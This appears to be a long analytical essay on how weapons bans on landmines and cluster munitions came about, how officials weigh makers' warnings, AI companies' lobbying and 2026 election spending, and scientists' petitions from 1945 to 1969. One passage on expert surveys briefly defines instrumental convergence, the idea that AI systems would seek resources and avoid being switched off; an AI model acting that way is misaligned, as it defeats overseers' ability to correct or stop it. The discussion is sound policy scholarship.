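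In a 2016 article the political scientist Margarita Petrova uses the term "rhetorical entrapment" for part of what happened to Britain. A government that justifies a weapon by a factual claim finds the weapon harder to defend when somebody disproves the claim. Former British commanders also wrote to *The Times* in favour of a ban as the Dublin conference opened, and the prime minister, Gordon Brown, overrode his defence ministry in the conference's final days. The United States, by contrast, kept the standard that the M85 study had undermined. In June 2008, weeks after Dublin, its defence secretary, Robert Gates, gave the armed forces until 2018 to stop using cluster munitions that failed more than 1 per cent of the time. The defence department dropped that deadline in 2017.

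### How much the insiders mattered

The order of events limits how much credit military experts can get for moving states in the mine campaign. The hospital reports, the ICBL, the American export moratorium and the Belgian ban all came before Blagden's study and the generals' letter. So did most of the growth in government support during the CCW talks. The experts may well have sped up the shift, particularly in Western defence ministries, but the campaign was already winning over states without them.

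Charities and survivors did more than technical insiders to move states, because without them the subject would not have been on the agenda. Delegates also found it hard to dismiss survivors in person. Branislav Kapetanović, who lost both arms and both legs while clearing cluster bomblets for the Yugoslav army, became a spokesman for the Cluster Munition Coalition and lobbied delegates throughout the Oslo process. His clearance work made him a technical insider too, though of a different kind from the people who made the weapons.

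Canada and Norway could do what charities and experts could not, because only a government can convene a treaty conference, set its voting rules and invite other governments. If Axworthy had said nothing in October 1996, forty or fifty states would have gone on supporting a ban in a forum that could not produce one. Another government might have taken Canada's place, and Austria and Belgium were certainly willing.

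The M85 study is the strongest case for expert influence. It came before the decision and addressed the exact argument that Britain and others were using, and those states did not get the exemption they wanted. But only one of its three authors came from a government laboratory, and none worked for the manufacturer. The three had the skill to check a manufacturer's claim independently, and a charity and a government were willing to present the result to negotiators.

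### Can opposition from great powers help a norm?

The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties, and scholars usually describe such norms as succeeding despite the great powers. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that they can also spread because of that opposition. When the most powerful states refuse to lead, smaller governments can, and some want the standing that leadership brings. Campaigners encourage them with public praise. On this account, early joiners are seeking standing rather than copying their peers or escaping criticism, and the norm cascade starts sooner than Finnemore and Sikkink expect.

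The dates and numbers support her on several points. Canada acted five months after the CCW's disappointing protocol on mines, and Norway acted as the 2006 conference was closing. Fifty states were about 27 per cent of the world's total in 1996, and 46 were about 24 per cent in 2007, so both surges began below the one-third mark that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest. Praise was plainly part of the method. The Nobel committee gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, two months before the signing. On the same day, President Yeltsin said that Russia would sign too, but it never did, which suggests that praise can achieve little with a state that wants to keep the weapon.

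Campaigners also used older methods, such as public criticism. Petrova cites a September 2008 press release in which the Cluster Munition Coalition praised Africa's continuing leadership, and another from that February in which campaigners accused nine governments of trying to weaken the draft treaty on behalf of the United States. The campaigners praised countries that had no cluster munitions and criticized American allies that owned them. Petrova's mechanism probably explains the early supporters' decisions better than Britain's.

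Two great powers took early steps against landmines. The United States' export moratorium was among the first official measures, and France, also a permanent member of the UN Security Council, asked for the review conference. American support helped the norm emerge, and the United States resisted later, when governments were drafting a complete ban. Cluster munitions fit her argument better, since the United States resisted a ban on them from the beginning.

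It is also difficult to separate the effect of great-power opposition from that of the voting rule. The CCW works by consensus, so one hostile great power can block any treaty there, and states that want one must negotiate it elsewhere. That deadlock created the opening for Canada and Norway. Under majority voting, the hostile power would have been outvoted, and perhaps no new process would have started. Great-power support can also lead to a ban, as it did in 1995, when the United States came round to a ban on blinding lasers and the CCW adopted one.

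Leaving the opponents out made clearer drafting possible. The Ottawa treaty allows no reservations and requires its members "never under any circumstances" to use mines, whereas the CCW distinguishes between types of mine. But leaving the opponents out also meant that the biggest users and producers made no promises. American allies also obtained an article in the cluster munitions treaty that lets them take part in joint operations with states that still use the weapon.

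Petrova is right that opposition can speed up the first rush of support for a treaty, but it does not seem to help bring in states after that. The cluster munitions treaty faced more opposition than the landmine treaty, yet after eighteen years it has 112 members, far fewer than the landmine treaty had at the same age. A Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) working paper for this year's review conference lists slower accessions among the treaty's problems. Armies valued cluster munitions more than mines, which may account for much of the difference.

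### What members of the treaties did

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the annual Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor, which the campaigns produce. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) calls this research "the de facto monitoring regime for both treaties". The researchers have an interest in showing that the bans work, but also in exposing violations, and they name member states that break the treaties.

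The campaigns' clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Ninety-four members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. These states had bought and stored the weapons, so destroying them was a change of practice, unlike a promise to forgo weapons they never wanted.

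A few members have missed the treaty's deadline for destroying their stockpiles. Greece should have finished by March 2008 and Ukraine by June 2010, but both still hold mines. Clearance has also been slow. The treaty gives members ten years to clear their land, but 26 of the 32 countries with current deadlines had been working on it for twenty years or more by 2025. Even so, the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift.

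Members of the two treaties have rarely used the banned weapons. No member of the cluster munitions treaty has used, acquired or transferred the weapon since joining, the Monitor reported in 2025. Compliance with the landmine treaty has been weaker. There are growing signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear, and it has tried to suspend the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border in July 2025, and Cambodia denied it. The denial suggests that both governments consider using mines shameful. Five European members have left the landmine treaty since the end of 2025, and one of them, Lithuania, had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, as Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) records.

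### What changed outside the treaties

States that never joined the landmine treaty also changed their behaviour, especially in trade and production. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production and "the virtual end" of transfers. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. By 2025 Landmine Monitor listed twelve that still made them or had not ruled it out, all of them outside the treaty. Only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) seemed to be actively making or developing them.

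The norm and the shrinking market probably both contributed. Once well over a hundred states had stopped buying mines, an exporter had few legal customers left, whatever its government thought about their morality. Some estimates also overstate the change. Landmine Monitor's early editions estimated that governments held hundreds of millions of mines, about 110 million of them in China, and later editions gave a far lower total. Part of that drop was a correction, because China eventually said it had fewer than five million.

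The United States has not joined the mine ban treaty, but for three decades it behaved much like a member. It stopped exporting mines in 1992 and made almost no use of them after the 1991 Gulf War, though it insisted on its right to use them. This restraint lasted through several changes of government until a partner at war asked for the weapon. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

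Russia and Myanmar, both at war, have shown hardly any restraint. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and government forces in Myanmar increased their use in 2024 and 2025. Iran and North Korea have laid mines along their borders. Non-state armed groups, which the treaty does not directly bind, used mines in ten member countries between mid-2024 and October 2025.

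Casualties have risen accordingly. Landmine Monitor 2026 counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602. These totals are a poor measure of whether states obey the treaty, because many Syrian victims were civilians returning home after the war to land already contaminated, and in 2024 home-made mines caused more casualties worldwide (2,077) than factory-made anti-personnel mines (1,540). But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines had tripled since 2020, and those mines come mostly from state arsenals.

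The split between treaty members and non-members is sharper for cluster munitions. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists the countries that still produce them or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia, Poland and Türkiye, and none of them belongs to the treaty. Britain, France and Germany, all former producers, are members. The treaty therefore removed several significant producers from the market, but not the largest.

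Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions in 2025 or the first half of 2026, according to the 2026 Monitor as cited by DanChurchAid, a Danish charity that clears mines. The Monitor's researchers could not verify further allegations against Israel and the United States. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that they also found new production in several countries. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons, but it has since agreed a three-year contract with the United States.

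Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 through leftover bomblets, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a founding member of the campaign, calls this the second-highest annual total since the Monitor's records began.

Some stigma reaches beyond the treaty's members. During the period that the 2025 Monitor covers, Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the treaty, both protested that an enemy had used cluster munitions against them. By Finnemore and Sikkink's justification test, such complaints are evidence of a norm, since a government has no reason to single out a weapon that everyone considers normal. Israel's production contract shows that a government can accept the norm when it is the target and still supply the weapon.

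## Why officials believe or discount a maker's warning

The maker of the M85 bomblet vouched for its reliability, but officials had good reason to discount that assurance because the company was selling the bomblets. A maker's warning against its own product seems more believable because it appears to run against the maker's interest. How far officials should believe the warning depends on what the person who gave it lost by doing so, and on whether that person might still profit from it.

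### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that is more believable than words because it involves a sacrifice that an insincere actor would be unlikely to make. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Even a degree that taught nothing useful could help employers identify abler applicants, provided that less able students found it harder to get. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments that threaten war. They can make a sacrifice at once, for instance by mobilising troops, or make a public commitment that will embarrass them if they break it. Makers can also do either, since an engineer who resigns gives up a job immediately, while a company that promises never to build a system loses something only if it breaks its word.

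Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a danger is serious. (The numbers here are invented.) An engineer signs an open letter, and the official judges that she would be twice as likely to sign if the danger were serious than if it were not. That doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or about 33 per cent. If she instead resigns or refuses a contract, and the official judges this ten times as likely if the danger is serious, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71 per cent.

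The strength of a resignation as evidence depends on how much more likely engineers are to resign if the danger is real than if it is not, rather than on what they give up by leaving. Suppose that five engineers in a hundred would resign if the danger were real and one in two hundred if it were not, a ratio of ten. Now add five in a hundred who would leave in either case to start a competitor, and would cite the danger when they left. The ratio drops below two, and an official who had put the chance of real danger at 20 per cent should raise it only to 31 per cent.

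The example also assumes that the official had this engineer in mind beforehand. At a company with 2,000 engineers, the original numbers imply about a hundred resignations if the danger is real and ten if it is not. An official who reads about one resignation there, and knows there were no others, should feel reassured.

A personal loss makes a warning more credible only if the person giving the warning expected the loss. If the signers of Szilard's petition did not foresee what it would do to their careers, their signatures were no better evidence than signatures given at no personal risk.

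Officials can act without being convinced. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. The official in the example put the probability above that before anyone signed anything. Warnings should therefore matter most to officials who start out thinking the danger almost impossible. For someone who starts at 0.1 per cent, the resignation raises the estimate to about 1 per cent, which is still tiny but could be enough to justify prevention.

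### Signers who rely on one another

If ten engineers sign the letter and each decided independently, the official should double the odds ten times. The odds become 1,024 to 4, a probability of more than 99 per cent. This calculation is right for almost no real letter, because signers rarely decide independently.

Suppose the first engineer thinks for herself and the other nine mostly follow her. Each follower signs automatically four times in five. Otherwise they judge for themselves, and sign with a probability of 40 per cent if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it is not. Overall, each follower is 88 per cent likely to sign if the danger is real and 84 per cent likely if it is not, so each follower's signature hardly changes the odds. All ten signatures together raise the official's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to about 43 per cent.

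Shared sources can be a worse problem than signers copying one another. Suppose an official puts the chance of danger at 20 per cent, and all the signers rely on one laboratory's report, which is twice as likely to warn of a danger when it is real as when it is not. Even a thousand signatures cannot raise the official's estimate above 33 per cent. AI researchers read the same papers and go to the same conferences, and many have worked for the same few companies. A letter signed by people from rival companies, or from countries that do not share data, should therefore carry more weight than a longer one from a single circle.

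Refusals to sign are also evidence. With the same numbers, an engineer's refusal after considering the letter should lower the official's estimate from 20 to about 16 per cent. If three engineers sign and seven refuse, his estimate ends up at 21 per cent, almost unchanged. In practice, however, he can rarely tell engineers who refused from those who never saw the letter.

### How far AI researchers agree

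Researchers who persuade governments often do so as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Belfield, drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, lists conditions that help such a community. It helps if the issue is uncertain and prominent and if there is respected data. It also helps if the experts are credible, are more united than their opponents, have access to officials, and get involved early or while the questions are still technical. Their goals should also fit the norms of the institutions they address. In 2020 Belfield thought AI researchers broadly met these conditions, but he was unsure they would stay united.

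In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of those who answered, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. Doing so would be a strong sign of conviction because it would put their jobs at risk, but they risked nothing by saying so in a survey. Only 524 of the 3,030 people contacted answered, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to.

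Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the answers with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. Researchers trusted scientific associations most, and trusted Facebook least among American technology companies. An official who trusts the military as much as the public does may therefore think a warning about weapons comes from people who dislike soldiers. That seems unfair, since the researchers tolerated military logistics work.

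AI researchers agree much less about whether AI could destroy humanity. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Campaigners often cite a median estimate of 5 per cent from an earlier survey of machine learning researchers. So most researchers consider such a disaster unlikely, but a large minority put the risk far above what any regulator would accept for an aircraft.

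Some of this disagreement reflects unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell roughly into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they may not be able to control. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. An expert's doubts are weaker evidence against a danger if he has never met the main argument for it than if he has studied and rejected that argument. An official who sees two professors contradict each other on television can't easily tell whether the sceptic knows the argument.

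The same survey tested whether arguments for AI safety changed its experts' views by randomly assigning each expert one of four texts. Three were warnings by technologists: the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. This is one of the few direct tests of whether insiders can persuade other insiders, but with fewer than thirty people per text, it could have detected only large effects.

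### Publicity and rules that burden rivals

Critics of AI companies say that when a company calls its product dangerous, it is really advertising how powerful the product is.

A maker's warning can also advertise its product. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for stricter rules partly because its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. That finding was also good publicity for the model. But Anthropic released the model only to selected cyber defenders, giving up sales that a company interested only in publicity would have wanted.

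*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction created the enthusiasm for AI. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investment, which then made people worry. Publicity is also a more plausible motive for executives than for professors without shares or employees who quit. Even when a company issues a warning for publicity, that is not evidence that the danger is unreal. If the company would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is one, and an official who put the danger at 20 per cent beforehand should keep that estimate.

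Others suspect that large companies want rules because smaller ones can't afford to follow them. A licence is the best example, since much of the cost of getting one is the same for a company of fifty people as for one of five thousand. Anthropic (2026) addressed this suspicion when it first gave money to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, writing that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should cover only companies developing the most powerful models. Such an exemption answers the objection for most small companies, but less well for one that hopes to catch up, which will have to cross the threshold eventually. Some who make this objection also have interests of their own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent of state AI laws, invests in AI start-ups.

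### Distraction and the effect on the public

The third suspicion is that warnings about the distant future delay rules on what AI is doing now, such as discriminating against job applicants. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three preregistered online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

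The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect in the third experiment was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper suggests. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction, and that seems right. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely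 than catastrophic ones.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether people believe insiders, because the headlines varied the danger but not who warned of it. They also did not test officials, who have advisers and hear from lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, concludes that the results are evidence against warnings distracting individuals from present harms, but leave open whether warnings draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from those harms. There is some evidence on that from the European Union, whose parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which mostly regulates present uses, in June 2023. Weeks earlier, leading scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The warning evidently did not stop the law, although the companies had already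 tried to narrow it.

Warnings of extinction have not mobilised voters either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they were looking for effective messages. The November 2026 elections fit their view, since voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A Gallup poll had found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed such construction in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. If warnings about advanced AI have moved officials, they have probably done so directly rather than through voters.

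### What companies asked for and what they lobbied for

One way to judge whether a company's warning is sincere or commercially motivated is to compare its public requests for laws with its lobbying. A company risks little by asking for a law that nobody is about to pass. Its position on a pending bill is better evidence, because the bill may soon bind the company.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw the licences. A month later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that the company had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2022 it repeatedly argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, ChatGPT's precursor, should not count as "high risk", a label that brings duties on transparency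 and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had lobbied along similar lines. The text that the European Parliament approved included several amendments that OpenAI had proposed, according to a summary by eDiscovery Today (2023).

OpenAI replied, in a statement reprinted by PYMNTS, that EU policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that it supported the law's aims. Its two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since someone could believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors would need a licence. But on that view, the case for a licence should have grown stronger as the models improved. In May 2025, however, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous", as Tech Policy Press recorded. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* notes that the licensing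 agency had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023.

In between, President Biden, who had issued a sweeping order on AI's risks, had been replaced by President Trump, who wanted to remove barriers to AI. By September 2026 Trump's administration was reviewing new models under a voluntary scheme, and Altman called its review of OpenAI's next model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). His requests have followed the government's attitude to AI more closely than the capabilities of the models. That fits a company managing its relations with the government better than one trying to change its policy.

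Anthropic has been more consistent. It wants governments to have the power to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also opposes letting federal law override state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. These rules would bind Anthropic itself, but also its competitors, and a reputation for caution may help it win customers and staff.

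### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 American midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the election spending came from two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

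Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. The condition probably matters less than it seems, since money for public education can free other donors' money for advertisements.

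Forty million dollars is a large sum for a campaign group, but it is only $4 for every $100,000 of Anthropic's value, which is close to $1 trillion. An official can therefore learn little about Anthropic's sincerity from the sum, and more from the content of the rules that the company supports.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so officials can learn little from the result about what voters think of the subject. Most Republicans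 whom either network backed lost in the general election, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks accept some safeguards and disagree mainly over state laws, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But to a member of Congress, the spending looks like a public quarrel between insiders, and a politician who wants a reason to do nothing can point out that the makers of AI are paying for both sides.

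OpenAI's account of its political donations is disputed. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, that Brockman's gift was personal and that it supported "thoughtful regulation". Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the donors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose who funds them. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the head of Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, who in May listed OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this.

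OpenAI's employees had pressed for that June statement, and they seem to have changed more than the company's wording. Within weeks of their complaints about its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, OpenAI dropped the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff. The complaints came before each change, but so did bad publicity and the defeats of several candidates, so the employees may have been only one reason. Still, OpenAI's switch in Illinois is better evidence than its request for a licensing agency that Congress never created, because it took a position on a pending bill.

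## How scientists moved governments from within

Scientists who advise or petition a government usually have no product to protect, so officials have less reason to distrust them than to distrust a company. Between 1945 and 1995, some of these scientists helped to change government policy substantially, while others who were just as eminent achieved almost nothing.

### Cross's five conditions

Political scientists often explain this kind of influence by the strength of an epistemic community. In *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later*, Cross (2012) criticized researchers for mostly studying one case at a time and wrongly assuming that only scientists could form such a community. Belfield takes five conditions for persuasion from her work: the issue is prominent and uncertain, the experts have access to decision-makers, they have good data and aims that fit official norms, they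 are involved at an early or technical stage, and they are credible and united.

Cross doubts that uncertainty matters as much as other scholars have assumed. She also denies that scientific knowledge has a special power to persuade, because politicians cannot always tell scientists from people who claim to be scientists.

### The atomic bomb in 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, asked the government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries. Their main argument was that a surprise attack would destroy the trust the United States would need after the war to negotiate international control of atomic weapons, and that an arms race would follow.

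Franck took the report to Washington but did not see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, left it for Stimson. In a covering note, he pointed out that Franck's group had not considered the lives that the bomb might save. A few days later, the four scientific advisers to Stimson's committee on the bomb, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The state's response therefore stopped at attention, the lowest of the five levels. It would probably have got that far without Franck, because the committee had discussed a demonstration before the report reached Washington.

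Officials took scientific advice in 1945, but from other scientists. The Chicago laboratory was also divided. In July its director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of the staff. Fifteen per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective, and 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. An official could read the second option as support for bombing Hiroshima. Only 13 per cent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war.

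Szilard's petition, which never reached the President, is dated 17 July, the day after the first test. By then the government had spent about two billion dollars on the bomb and was preparing to invade Japan. Szilard had found it far easier to reach a president in 1939, when he wanted a bomb built. He drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium.

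The atomic scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic energy, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put it under a civilian commission. On international control, Franck's main concern, the United States offered in June 1946 to place its production of atomic weapons under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused the terms.

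### The pledge against missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures on a pledge not to seek or accept its funding. They thought the defence could not work and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. By the spring of 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the twenty leading physics departments.

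The pledge hardly affected the programme. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence companies, whose staff had not signed, and the office that funded university research had more applicants than it could support. Congress roughly doubled the budget for 1986 and raised it again for 1987, though each time it gave Reagan much less than he had asked for. The federal deficit and the doubts of the Senate's own defence specialists encouraged some members to cut his requests, and the pledge may have done so too.

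In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which included scientists from the weapons laboratories, concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work at all. Supporters of the programme found this harder to answer than the pledge, because the panel's members had seen classified data and had not refused to take part. The pledge probably failed because the government did not need the people who signed it.

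### Linus Pauling and the test ban

In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He was an insider only in a broad sense, since he had turned down a job on the bomb project. He later told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that he and his wife gave the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, about 9,000 signatures and that some 13,000 scientists eventually signed. He thought the petition had influenced President Kennedy, because a few years later Kennedy gave a speech calling for a treaty.

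Pauling's argument passes only one of the three tests of influence, the order of events. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By then fallout had been a public issue for nine years, since an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had pressed Kennedy for a treaty throughout. Pauling had poor access to policymakers. A Senate subcommittee questioned him in 1960 about who had collected his signatures, and in 1962 he picketed the White House before attending a dinner there.

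Other scientists were more directly involved in the treaty. In 1957 President Eisenhower created a science advisory committee in the White House, and the next year Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be policed. They agreed on a network of monitoring stations, but new data soon suggested that small underground explosions would be hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States then insisted on inspections, and the two sides never agreed on how many. The treaty left out underground tests because of this dispute and because the American military wanted to keep testing. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate to reject even the partial ban.

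The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was one of the most durable results of the period, in that none of its three original signatories has tested in the atmosphere since. But Pauling had asked for an end to all nuclear testing, and the United States carried out well over half of its roughly 1,000 tests after it signed. By removing the fallout, the treaty also removed most of the public pressure for a complete ban.

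### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

The petition that Meselson promoted against chemical and biological weapons reached the White House on 14 February 1967. Seventeen Nobel Prize winners signed it, according to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*. The signers asked President Johnson to order a study of policy, stop using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and declare that the United States would never use chemical or biological weapons first.

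Johnson's science adviser, who was sympathetic to the petition, wrote to the President about it that afternoon. In *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Hornig (1967) told Johnson that the five thousand signers were not simply attacking the Vietnam war in disguise. He suggested a statement against first use that would exempt riot gases and herbicides, the chemicals the scientists had complained about. The Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, agreed with the statement but did not want to override the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, without an urgent reason. Hornig listed two options for Johnson to approve or reject, but Johnson marked neither.

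Meselson's other route was slower and more personal. He described it at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's new arms control agency, which asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them, and his superior let him switch to chemical and biological weapons. When he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory, an officer showed him a seven-storey building with false windows and explained that the Army made anthrax there because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

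Meselson used the officer's reason to argue the opposite. A country that could afford hydrogen bombs, he reasoned, should want weapons of mass destruction to stay expensive, and so should not teach the world how to make a cheap one. This argument did not require him to persuade anybody that germ warfare was wicked. He spent the next few years writing papers, visiting congressional staff, and getting to know Henry Kissinger, whose office at Harvard was next to his laboratory. Soon after Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

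It is uncertain how much these papers contributed to the renunciation of November 1969, because Laird, the National Security Council and the British were all pushing the same way. Their influence on the decision about toxins a few months later is easier to judge. Toxins are poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes synthesise, and Nixon's announcement had left their status open. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them all, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger recommended renouncing those made by organisms but allowing those made by chemists.

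Nixon went further than Kissinger had advised and renounced both. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger with a short section on the President's authority and credibility. It quoted a Washington Post editorial asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that nothing else in the paper had mattered to the President, and that nobody much cared about toxins anyway. A copy with an assistant's notes shows that Kissinger's office read the paper.

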